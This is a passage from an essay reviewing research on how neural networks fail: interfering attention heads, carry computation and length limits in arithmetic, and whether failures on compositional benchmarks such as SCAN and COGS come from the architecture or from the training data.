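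The large network's routes implied an incoherent map, as Vafa and colleagues concluded, but they were wrong to infer that the network had no better map inside it.

### Mechanisms that others outweigh

In the taxi network, the map received an inaccurate position. A good mechanism can also produce the right result but be outweighed by other mechanisms. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied this in seven language models that had to close parentheses in computer code. For example, after "print(str(str(str(123", the model must produce four closing parentheses. All the models closed one or two correctly, but GPT-2 XL never succeeded with three or four.

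The researchers checked which number of parentheses each head favoured on its own. In CodeLlama-7b, one head was almost always right for all four numbers, whereas the full model averaged 96%. They then ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the output of the best ones by between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. The heads contained enough information to solve the problem, but the rest of the network had outweighed them.

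Rai and colleagues define "sound" loosely, as at least 70% accurate on more than one of the four versions of the task. No head in GPT-2 XL reached that level on all four. The examples followed a fixed template in which only the number inside the parentheses changed, and the researchers acknowledge that this synthetic data may have exaggerated the effect. Amplification failed to fix the four-parenthesis version of the task in GPT-2 Small. It helped less in arithmetic, raising Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to 35% and Llama3-8B's on addition from 82% to 84%.

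Pythia-6.9B also has duplicate mechanisms. The researchers found two sets of four heads with no head in common, and amplifying either set raised the model's accuracy on four parentheses to about 100%.

#### Logic and belief

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and its validity depends only on its form. "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions" is valid (assuming apples exist), although the second premise is absurd. Language models, like people, are more likely to accept an argument if its content is believable. Queloz and Beckmann attribute this to interference, in which mechanisms that respond to content outweigh a circuit that evaluates form.

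The studies cited for this view support a weaker claim. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) gave GPT-2 Medium premises such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Some early attention heads push the model towards B by repeating the first premise. Other heads detect that B has occurred twice, another head suppresses it, and later heads carry C to the output. This circuit was necessary for the task, and it restored the model's full performance when they replaced the output of all other heads with averages.

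The circuit was also necessary when words replaced the letters. With false premises, such as "All people are blond", it was no longer sufficient, since keeping only the circuit did not restore the model's performance. That result fits the interference account poorly. If the other heads only interfered with the circuit, it should have done better without them, so the model apparently needs some of those heads for such sentences. Kim and colleagues do find that beliefs affect the process. They changed the subject of the first premise, which should make no difference. This hardly affected the model's preference for the right answer with letters but affected it strongly with words. They conclude that the mechanism transfers between contents but does not consist of abstract logical rules.

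*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge whether syllogisms are valid. Its most successful method compares the model's activations on a new argument with stored activations from arguments whose validity is known. If the closest matches are mostly valid, the method pushes the activations in the direction that favours "valid". Otherwise, it pushes them in the opposite direction. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6% and cut the measured effect of content from 17.5 points to 4.0.

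The activations must therefore contain information about validity that the model doesn't fully use. But the method itself reads that information and uses it to push the answer, so the improvement does not show that the model already has a circuit for logic that could determine the answer. A simpler version, which applied the same push to every argument, had mixed effects on other reasoning tests. On one, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 56.4% in a Qwen model and fell from 62.2% to 52.2% in a Gemma model.

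### Whether an ineffective mechanism is worth having

For any single answer, a sound mechanism that doesn't determine the output makes the user no safer than if the mechanism were absent. An accurate map inside the network doesn't help a passenger whose taxi attempts an illegal turn. Queloz and Beckmann's definition therefore requires the output to come from a sound mechanism that the case correctly activates.

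They reply that the remedy differs. A network that lacks a sound mechanism needs more of its basic training. If the mechanism is present but inactive, wrongly applied or outweighed, a shorter course of further training may be enough. If the model has too little room to compute, it may only need to write out more steps. They cite Venhoff and colleagues (2026), who studied a model without special training for reasoning. The model could already plan, check and backtrack, and adding a simple classifier that selected which of these to do next closed most of the gap with a fully trained reasoning model.

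The parenthesis study supports this reply, because scaling ten heads takes far less computation than training a new model. The taxi study supports it less directly. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding long rides far from the destination to the training data, but the repair they tested relies on knowing where the taxi is. Anyone who knows that and has a street map can reject illegal turns without looking inside the network.

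Diagnosing a failure can help users even before anyone repairs the model. Someone who knows that the taxi network loses its position late in long rides can use it only for short ones, or check its turns more carefully after the sixtieth move. If the network's map were wrong, short rides through the badly mapped streets would be risky too.

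## Whether learned arithmetic extends to longer numbers

The taxi network made most of its errors on long rides, even though it contained a good map. Length also causes errors in arithmetic, where it is easier to study because researchers can train a network on sums of up to 20 digits and then test it on sums of 21. A network that adds column by column should still work on the longer sums, but heuristics for short sums should stop helping. A network with several mechanisms could have the right procedure and still fail to track its position in a long number.

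### Why the first digit can be the hardest

People learn at school to add from the right. For 4999 + 5001, the units give 9 + 1 = 10, so they write 0 and carry 1. The tens give 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, the hundreds do the same, and the thousands give 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so the sum is 10,000. Each step needs only two digits and any carry from the step before.

A language model normally writes the answer from left to right, so it has to compute whether a carry will reach the thousands column before writing the first digit. The hundreds and the tens each add up to 9, so each column passes on a carry only if it receives one. The first digit therefore depends on the units. If the second number were 5000, the answer would be 9999, which differs in every digit and is one digit shorter.

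*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) presents evidence that language models look only one column ahead when adding. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, which produces no carry on its own, so such a model starts its answer with 3. But the units produce a carry that raises the tens to 10, and the answer is 402. With random digits, a column adds up to 9 only one time in ten, so this shortcut usually works. Two such columns in a row occur one time in a hundred. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), almost all the errors that networks made on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, two of them consecutive.

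Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, separated the effect of length from that of carries. They trained small transformers on sums with a letter before each digit to mark its place, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7. Networks did well on longer random sums whether they wrote the leading digit or the units first. The researchers then tested 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain of carries. Most networks that wrote the units first solved these once their training included sums of more than 40 digits. Networks that wrote the leading digit first failed, but they improved when the researchers made long chains common in training. A network can therefore score well on long random sums with a method that uses only the next few columns to work out each carry.

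### How networks represent carries

A model that writes from the left could estimate the carry instead of working it out column by column. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found signs of this in Qwen3-4B, a small language model, when it added three 10-digit numbers. They define a "carry potential" for each column:

*Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …*

Here *r₁* is the sum of the digits one column to the right, *r₂* is the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The true carry is *Φ* rounded down. For the thousands column of 4999 + 5001, *Φ* is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 1, so the carry is 1. For the same column of 4999 + 5000, *Φ* is 0.999, so the carry is 0.

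The model's activations varied smoothly with *Φ*, and its errors clustered where *Φ* was close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues estimate that the model's internal value of *Φ* has a typical random error of 0.05, which is fifty times the difference between 1 and 0.999. Their estimate comes from sums of three numbers and may not apply exactly to this example. But a model that works this way will be unreliable whenever a distant column decides the carry. Its method applies to any digits, but longer numbers have more columns where it can make a mistake.

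The carry seems to be the weak point. Wen and colleagues used one probe for the column sum and another for the carry potential, and corrected the model's digit when it disagreed with both. In one version, this got 86.7% of digits right. Supplying the true column sum raised that to 90.5%, and supplying the true carry raised it to 96.0%. They also changed the digit by pushing the final layer's activations towards a higher carry, and cases near a boundary needed a smaller push. That test shows how the last layer turns a carry into a digit, but not how earlier layers compute the carry.

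Other attempts to control a carry have failed. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, could read carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, but swapping the supposed carry between two problems rarely changed the answer as expected. The problems were chosen so that a different carry should change only one digit of the answer. Distributed alignment search produced the expected answer in at most 12.5% of cases, and direct activation patching never did.

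A small network trained to do arithmetic gives clearer results. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any steps. With spaces between the digits, the best network got 89% of answers exactly right, compared with 1% for a network without spaces. The spaces may help by giving the network a place to prepare each digit. At the space before a digit, the network represents the carry as an angle on a ring. When the researchers replaced this state with the one from another problem, the digit in one middle column of the answer changed to match the other problem's carry in up to 84% of cases.

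The paired problems nearly always had the same column sum, so the copied state may have contained the sum with the carry already added. The researchers trained only one network without spaces, and made problems with many carries unusually common in training. The study shows that a network can learn to use something like an explicit carry, but every problem had four-digit numbers, so we can't tell from it whether the mechanism extends to longer ones.

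### Which algorithms should extend

Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to predict which tasks transformers will still solve when the inputs get longer. They used RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and it allows only simple operations on positions, such as moving to the next one. They conjectured that a transformer will probably solve longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and no shorter program fits the training data.

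Counting and sorting have short programs in RASP-L, and networks that learned these tasks could also do them on longer inputs. Parity, which asks whether a string contains an even number of 1s, has no short program because the natural method updates a running answer once per symbol. Ordinary addition is hard to express in RASP-L because it requires finding matching digits in two numbers. On parity and addition, networks did no better than chance when inputs were five or more tokens longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues claim only that a short program predicts success on longer inputs, not that the networks run it.

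Huang, Yang and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024). Their theorem concerns an ideal learner that picks one of the simplest transformers that are correct on every input up to length *n*/2. If one procedure of a suitable kind solves the task at every length, then for all large enough *n*, the chosen transformer is correct on every input up to length *n*. Many of these procedures can be written in a language called C-RASP. Real training only approximates the ideal learner, but *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports experiments in which transformers failed to generalize to longer inputs on tasks that a version of C-RASP cannot express.

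The theorem does not specify how long the training inputs must be, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no general method can calculate this for C-RASP programs with two or more layers. Two programs can agree on every short input and differ on a very long one. A method for calculating the input length needed to tell any two programs apart could also be used to decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have proved that no method can do this for every equation. The problem resembles telling "plus" from "quus", except that here the learner also knows a limit on the size of the rule.

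For transformers with fixed numerical precision, as real ones have, Yang and colleagues found a bound on the input length a learner needs. The bound grows exponentially with the size of the program, and in the worst case the learner does need an input that long. Even if the bound only doubled with each symbol, a program of 40 symbols could require inputs about a trillion characters long. Networks often need far less in practice. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers worked well on longer inputs for tasks that fixed-precision networks can express.

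Networks still fail on some tasks that are learnable in theory, such as parity for strings with at most 50 1s. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that the number of training examples sufficient for such a task may grow exponentially with the limit on 1s. The number grows much more slowly for checking whether a string has more than a given number of 1s, and networks did much better on that task. These results are upper limits on how many examples are needed, so they make the failure on parity unsurprising but don't prove that it had to happen.

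### What better position codes achieved

A transformer needs a code for each token's position, and ordinary codes count from the start of the text, so the units digits of two numbers being added get unrelated codes. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) wrote every number with the units first and counted positions within each number, so that digits in the same column share a code. During training, they started the count at a random point up to 100, so that even short sums exposed the network to high position codes.

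Networks trained on numbers of at most 20 digits added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. Some solved sums with 120 digits, six times the training length, while the previous best methods had reached two and a half times. Reusing the same layers in a loop and feeding the input back in at each layer raised average accuracy beyond the training range from 92.9% to 99.1%. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) also found that repeating a step as often as the problem required helped with addition, parity and copying on longer inputs.

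These results suggest that earlier networks failed largely because they could not line up the digits. But the designers supplied the alignment, the networks learned only arithmetic or similar tasks, and they still cannot handle numbers longer than their position codes cover. The length of the numbers used in training also matters. In *Position Coupling* (2024), a one-layer network trained on numbers of up to 160 digits did well at 500 digits, but training on up to 40 or 80 digits was not enough.

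Even a good method may produce unreliable networks. McLeish and colleagues describe earlier work with place markers in which training runs differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. Some of the networks were nearly perfect on 100-digit sums, while others got every 90-digit sum wrong. A user therefore has to test the particular network, because the success of another network with the same design and data is only weak evidence that this one will work.

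### What writing out the steps changes

Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer repeat an operation as many times as the input requires, which its fixed number of layers otherwise prevents. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to compute parity (whether an input has an odd or even number of 1s) by writing the running answer after each 1. Most of these networks solved inputs of length 50 once they had trained on lengths above 35. Satariyan and colleagues built a multiplication network that reached 100% accuracy when it wrote out its work.

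Writing down intermediate results also removes small errors by rounding them. If a model computes a carry as 1.03 and writes "1", later steps can start from an exact value. But if it writes "0", the mistake may persist in later steps.

Writing out steps creates its own length problem, because the model must find the right earlier step in a growing text. In theory, written steps let a transformer run any computer program. But *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a fixed set of symbols and standard position codes, the programs a transformer can be guaranteed to extend to longer inputs solve only problems in the class TC⁰. This class contains problems that shallow parallel circuits can solve, including addition, but probably excludes many tasks that require long chains of dependent steps. Giving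 each memory location a unique label and recording every change of value removes the limit. Such labels also improved results in the paper's experiments.

Dalton examined whether a language model uses the carries it writes down. He compared versions of Olmo-3-7B from three stages of its later training: imitation of example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Probes read carries about equally well from the first and last versions, but the written reasoning differed more. When given one another's reasoning, all three versions did best with the text from the final one.

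Dalton also prevented the final version from attending to two adjacent statements, one that computed a carry and one that used it. This changed the relevant digit more often than hiding a random pair did. Hiding only the statement that used the carry had little extra effect, perhaps because the model could recover the value from the previous statement. The written carries therefore seem to serve partly as memory. But hiding them also disturbed other digits, and a model that does better when given someone else's reasoning may be copying the answer from it. The problems had at most six digits, and the final version often failed to finish the longest ones, so the study provides little evidence about long sums.

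### A missing algorithm or many small errors

A model can follow the right procedure and still fail on long inputs. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is 0.999ⁿ, which is 90.5% for 100 steps and 36.8% for 1,000. Someone who saw only the second figure might wrongly conclude that the model had no general method.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this formula fitted their data badly. They propose that small errors in attention add up over the text, and that the model gives a wrong answer when the total crosses a threshold. The total error can point in *q* independent directions, and its typical size grows in proportion to the number of steps, *c*. For *q* = 2, their formula for accuracy simplifies to

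*a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))*

where *r* measures the noise. The table compares the two formulas, with *r* chosen so that they agree at 100 steps.

| Steps | Independent errors | Accumulating error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 300 | 74.1% | 23.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 2.3% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays nearly perfect for a long stretch and then falls steeply. This can look like the sudden collapse that Barman and colleagues took as a sign of a missing rule.

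Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which wrote out reasoning. It fitted well in nearly every case but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. They suspect the model switches methods as the numbers grow. When they prompted it to split the numbers into digits and follow fixed steps, the formula fitted. This supports their explanation, but they did not examine the model's activations, and the new prompt may have changed more than the method. A good fit also doesn't prove that attention causes the errors, since a version of the formula in which the noise grew more slowly fitted about as well.

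The same work takes up a 2025 dispute. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues, tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. It suggested that the models' reasoning collapses beyond a certain complexity. In response, Raju and Netrapalli gave models an exact rule for every move and asked for the first *c* moves of a 10-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves in all. They shuffled the disks' labels so that the models could not recite a known solution. Accuracy collapsed in the same way and followed their formula.

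The models had a method in front of them, so they did not fail for lack of one. That weakens the case that their reasoning collapsed, although they may have stopped following the method at some point rather than kept following it with more and more frequent errors. Either way, someone who needs 1,000 correct moves cannot rely on them.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and write only the answer. Every model that worked without running code became much less accurate as the numbers grew. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. The mistakes were far from random, with two kinds accounting for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Either the model shifted one number sideways, or it got a borderline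 carry wrong by carrying from a column that adds up to 9 or failing to carry from one that adds up to 10.

GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. It reads digits in groups of three from the left, so other lengths leave a shorter group at the end. Column addition works the same way for any number of digits, so this pattern suggests that the model has trouble aligning digits, as the work on position codes would lead us to expect.

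Errors at borderline carries were roughly independent and about equally likely at each one. Bie and colleagues tested sums with exactly 15 borderline carries, typically about 75 digits long, and found that the position of the first mistake was often close to what a constant error rate predicts. This need not contradict Raju and Netrapalli, who compared sums of different lengths, because the error rate could be nearly constant within a 75-digit sum and still be higher than in a 20-digit one.

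### Experiments that could decide

Interventions could distinguish these explanations, though accuracy at each length cannot. A researcher could stop a model partway through a long sum and give it a fresh prompt with only the remaining digits and the correct carry. Accuracy should recover if noise from the long text causes the errors, but if the model lacks a rule for certain combinations of digits, it should keep failing on them. Varying the chain of carries while holding the length fixed would show how many digits ahead the model uses.

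A stricter test would change the carry inside the model and check that the next digit changes accordingly, any new carry moves to the following column, and the rest of the answer stays the same. Dalton knows of no study that has found a representation in a language model that passes this test. Satariyan and colleagues suggest pairing problems with different column sums to test whether their network stores the carry separately.

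Researchers would then have to repeat the test on the same components at different lengths. If those components handled both 10-digit and 100-digit sums, a user could measure how their errors grow and estimate the risk at 200 digits. If the model switched to other components at 60 digits, as Gemini 2.5 Pro might do if it changes method, the user could infer little about longer sums from results on shorter ones.

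## Whether failures on new combinations come from the network or its training data

Inputs can be new because they are longer than the training examples or because they combine familiar parts in new ways. Someone who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can work out "jump twice" without having heard it before. From 2017 onwards, small networks often failed such tests, and researchers still disagree about why. A network of the same design trained on different data should still fail if the architecture is the cause, but could succeed if the training data are.

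### How a compositional benchmark works

Researchers usually build a compositional benchmark from a small artificial grammar that generates both the inputs and the correct outputs. They leave certain combinations out of the training set and test networks on those, making sure every part of each combination appears in training.

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network has to translate into actions. In its best-known test, the network is trained on "jump" (JUMP) only by itself, but on other verbs in many combinations, such as "walk twice" (WALK WALK). It then has to translate "jump twice". In Evans's similar test, the speaker met a new name in one sentence and had to understand it in others.

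Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, an older type that reads one word at a time. When they divided the commands at random, the best network translated 99.8% of the unseen ones correctly. On new commands containing "jump", the best network translated 1.2% correctly.

The same test with "turn left" gave 90.3% accuracy, and the training data explain the difference. "Walk left" translates as LTURN WALK, so the training set contained the action LTURN in many combinations even though the command "turn left" always stood alone. JUMP never appeared in combination. A learner that had the rule for "twice" would not need combined examples of "jump", but these networks did. When Lake and Baroni added 8 combined "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy on the others rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%.

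The COGS benchmark (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is closer to English. A network translates a sentence into a logical form that lists who did what. For example, "A cat smiled" becomes "cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)", where x₁ is the cat and x₂ is the smiling. The numbers are the words' positions in the sentence, counting from zero. In training, prepositional phrases occur only in objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The test includes sentences where the phrase is part of the subject, such as "The cake on the table burned".

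Kim and Linzen trained transformers and recurrent networks that got 96% to 99% of new sentences of familiar kinds right, but only 16% to 35% of those that required new combinations. Of the 21 kinds of new combination, 18 test lexical generalisation, which means using a known word in a new position. For example, "hedgehog" is always a subject in training and an object in the test. The other three test structural generalisation, which means using a known phrase structure in a new position or nesting it more deeply. Accuracy on these three was zero or close to it. A transformer five times larger did no better, and showing each new word 100 times instead of once helped only with the lexical tests.

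An average over all 21 kinds can hide this failure. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) reports that other researchers raised transformers' overall score from 35% to 81% by changing the position codes and training for longer, but accuracy on the structural tests stayed at zero. Each kind has the same number of test sentences, so a network that solved every lexical case and no structural one would score 85.7%. A later benchmark, SLOG, therefore adds 17 structural categories, according to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026).

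Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, tried to measure how new the combinations in a test are. Their benchmark, CFQ, has 239,357 questions that a network translates into database queries. If the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Who produced Inception?" has familiar parts, which they call atoms, in a new combination, or compound. They define compound divergence as

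*D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 qₖ^0.9*

where *pₖ* is the weighted share of compound *k* in the training set and *qₖ* is its share in the test set. *D* is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no compound in common. The small exponent on *pₖ* means that the presence of a compound in training matters much more than its frequency. Keysers and colleagues kept the distribution of atoms nearly constant and raised *D* to about 0.7. The accuracy of all three architectures they tested fell sharply as *D* rose.

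### The case against the architecture

Kim and Linzen concluded that better results would require "a stronger structural bias" than transformers and recurrent networks have. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) states a similar view in its title and describes lexical generalisation in COGS as learning to fill fixed templates. A network that has learned the template "X liked Y" can substitute "hedgehog" for Y. But it has no template for a subject with a prepositional phrase, so it would have to build one from smaller parts.

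The explanation fits the scores, but a flaw in the benchmark could also make several architectures fail together. Wu and colleagues found that part of the difficulty came from the format of COGS answers. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected text exactly, and each variable is written as three tokens: "x", an underscore and a number. The first two carry no information, and removing them raised a transformer's accuracy on one lexical test from 62.4% to 81.1%.

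The numbering caused more trouble. Subjects usually come first in an English sentence, so the prepositional phrases in training always had fairly high numbers, and their terms never came first in the logical form. Wu and colleagues changed a few training sentences by moving the object to the front or inserting "um", which changed the numbers but not the meaning. Accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects rose from 0% to 20.5%. They also joined training sentences together, so that networks trained on long outputs without deeper nesting, and results on deeply nested sentences improved greatly.

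Such details can also make a benchmark too easy. When Wu and colleagues replaced the position numbers with random ones, accuracy fell, which suggests that the networks had been using word order to help choose which variable to write.

### Whether the test is fair

A failure counts against a network only if the training data contained enough information to find the right answer. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) proposes a formal test for this. It describes a task as a tree of functions, each of which combines the results of the functions below it. A simple baseline learner is given the tree and, for each training example, the right result at every point in it. The learner memorises a separate lookup table for each function. The training data are fair if it can then solve the whole task.

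The example uses formulas such as "T ⇒ F", read as "if true, then false". Such a formula is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A learner that has seen "T ⇒ F" and "F ⇒ not T" has stored that "T ⇒ F" is false and that "not T" gives F, so it can work out that "T ⇒ not T" is false without having seen it. Four well-chosen formulas are enough for the learner to solve all eight in the example.

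By this standard, the COGS test with "The cake on the table burned" is unfair, because the function that joins a subject to a verb never received a subject with a prepositional phrase in training. Wu and colleagues point out that a learner could reasonably infer that such phrases belong only in objects, since real languages often treat subjects and objects differently. Generalising can also be a mistake. English speakers say "Emma donated the book to the museum" but not "Emma donated the museum the book", although "gave" allows both patterns. COGS leaves out such exceptions. As with "plus" and "quus", the training sentences fit both the rule the COGS designers intended and a narrower one.

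*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) argues that this definition is too strict. Geiger and colleagues define a property that is sufficient for fairness, but elsewhere call it a "minimal requirement". If the property were required, no test of structural generalisation could be fair, yet people readily understand sentences with long grammatical subjects whose exact structure is new to them.

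The objection shows that a good learner can sometimes go beyond what the lookup tables contain. But people have seen many other kinds of complicated grammatical subject, while a network trained on COGS has been given almost none, so what we can fairly expect of a learner depends on the rest of its training data. Even fair data are not always enough for a network to succeed. Geiger and colleagues built a provably fair task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and standard networks still failed. Only networks designed for that task did well, and they still made mistakes.

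### Whether the training data are too uniform

Moisio and colleagues argue that the structural tests were hard because the training data lacked "type diversity". The type diversity of noun phrases, for example, is the number of different ways the training sentences build them. "A cat" and "the mice" count as one way, and "a cat on a mat" as a second. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three ways to build a noun phrase: a common noun with an article, a name, and a noun with a prepositional phrase. A network therefore gets plenty of evidence that nouns can replace one another, but little evidence that noun phrases can.

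Their first experiment compared this explanation with the one based on position numbers. Wu and colleagues had also added phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship" to both subjects and objects, which raised accuracy on the prepositional phrases to 24.7%. If the new position numbers in subjects caused the gain, adding the phrases to subjects alone should raise accuracy about as much. Moisio and colleagues got 32.0% with the phrases in both positions and 0.2% with them only in subjects. The networks apparently needed training examples showing that another kind of noun phrase could occur in both positions.

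They then added more kinds of phrase to COGS, one after another, and trained 12 transformers on each version. None of the training sets had a prepositional phrase in a subject. Each row of the table includes the additions above it.

| Added to the training sentences | Accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Only more sentences of the old kinds | 1.7% | 1.7 |
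| Phrases like "eating a bone" in subjects | 6.2% | 4.3 |
| The same phrases in objects | 16.8% | 8.5 |
| Adjectives | 26.0% | 13.7 |
| Relative clauses ("that walked") | 55.4% | 18.2 |
| Plurals | 69.3% | 12.7 |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% | 10.2 |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% | 1.9 |

Adding 60% more sentences of the old kinds made no difference (first row), so the amount of data was not the cause. Under the hypothesis, verb tenses should have little effect because they don't make noun phrases more varied, and the rise of four points is small compared with the spread between networks. The last step is harder to interpret because the invented phrases, such as "the dog a2 a deck", join two nouns with a nonsense word, much as a preposition does. They have their own label in the logical form, but their similarity to prepositional phrases may have helped as much as the added variety.

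The SCAN experiments separated these effects better. Moisio and colleagues made 120 training sets of roughly equal size, varying the number of verbs, of patterns for verb phrases (such as "jump opposite right") and of patterns that rearrange three verb phrases. For each of these three kinds, they chose one verb or pattern to test and showed it in training only in its simplest use. Accuracy was around 0% to 3% when training included few others of the same kind, and between 60% and 90% when it included many. When diversity was similar, the tests on patterns were no harder than the test on verbs.

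Adding 90 verb-phrase patterns to the grammar had mixed effects. It raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14% when there were 10 extra verbs, but lowered it from 93% to 76% when there were 90, probably because each pattern then had fewer examples. MLC varies the data differently, by training a network on many different grammars.

In these experiments, accuracy rose with compound divergence, whereas Keysers and colleagues had found that it fell. Both can happen because compound divergence (*D*) can rise without any change to the test. Suppose the training and test sets each consist half of pattern A and half of pattern B, so that *D* = 0. If eight other patterns join the training set and each of the ten makes up a tenth of it, *D* rises to 1 − 2 × 0.1^0.1 × 0.5^0.9, or about 0.15, even though the training set still contains A and B. Keysers and colleagues mostly raised *D* by making the test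 less like the training set, and Moisio and colleagues raised it by giving the network more patterns to learn from. Compound divergence alone therefore can't predict how hard a test will be.

The gains on SLOG were smaller. Average accuracy over the 13 categories Moisio and colleagues tested rose from 27.7% to 47.7%, mostly because of more varied noun phrases but partly because of changes to the format. Accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects rose from nearly zero to about 35%, while accuracy on relative clauses in subjects reached only 1.8%.

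Moisio and colleagues stress that their results do not show that transformers would generalise perfectly, or as well as people, if the data were diverse enough. Accuracy usually levelled off before 100%. They tested only transformers, used one set of training settings per experiment, and found large differences between random seeds. They think the gap between lexical and structural generalisation is probably insignificant in networks trained on real text, which has many more kinds of noun phrase, but they did not test this.

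Even so, the COGS result is strong evidence that transformers can use a known phrase structure in a new position, because the same architecture did so after different training. But the result doesn't show what the networks learned. A network that scores 73% may have learned one rule for all noun phrases that it sometimes fails to apply, or several narrower rules that cover most of the test.

### When the combinations are not new

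A language model pretrained on a large body of text usually does better on these benchmarks than a network trained only on the benchmark. But the combinations are missing only from the benchmark's own training set. The COGS training set never uses "hedgehog" as an object, but a language model has probably read about people who saw or fed hedgehogs, and many sentences with subjects like "the cake on the table". For such a model, the test may contain no new combinations.

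*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) replaced words in the benchmarks with words that pretrained models had not seen in pretraining. The accuracy of these models dropped sharply, but the accuracy of networks trained from scratch did not. Some of the drop may have occurred because a completely new word is hard to learn from little data, but the pretrained models' original scores clearly depended on the models having seen the words before.

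*Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that pretraining only on languages other than English, or only on computer code, also improved results on SCAN and COGS. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made them worse. The models must have learned something useful besides English words, perhaps because other languages and code also nest phrases inside one another. They may have learned a general ability to combine parts, or they may have become familiar with similar structures, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

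Further training can also raise the scores. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) first trained two pretrained models, with seven and eight billion parameters, to imitate right answers. They then used reinforcement learning, having each model produce eight answers to each question and training it to favor the better ones. The larger model's accuracy rose from 81.1% to 83.9% on COGS, and from 11.9% to as much as 23.4% on SCAN commands that need longer action sequences than those in training.

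Much of that gain came from choosing better among answers the model could already produce. On the long SCAN commands, the model trained only by imitation was right 11.0% of the time on its first try, but at least one of ten tries was right for 23.8% of the commands. After reinforcement learning, the first try was right 23.9% of the time, but the share of commands with at least one right answer in ten tries rose only to 24.4%.

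### What a score lets one predict

A high score supports predicting that the same network will do well on more items of the same kinds in the same format, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer on any particular item. One of Lake and Baroni's networks made only 45 errors in the "turn left" test. It translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left", which most people would expect to be easier.

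Predictions about other kinds of combination are even less reliable. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) shows that a network can do well on SCAN without generalising strongly. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* found that compositional benchmarks often rank models differently, so a model that leads on one may not lead on another.

A low score is evidence that networks with the same design, similar training data and the same answer format will do badly on the same test. It is weak evidence of what the design could do with other data, as the rise from 1.7% to 92.4% shows. It also doesn't show that a large language model will fail, since these models train on text with far more kinds of phrase than COGS contains.

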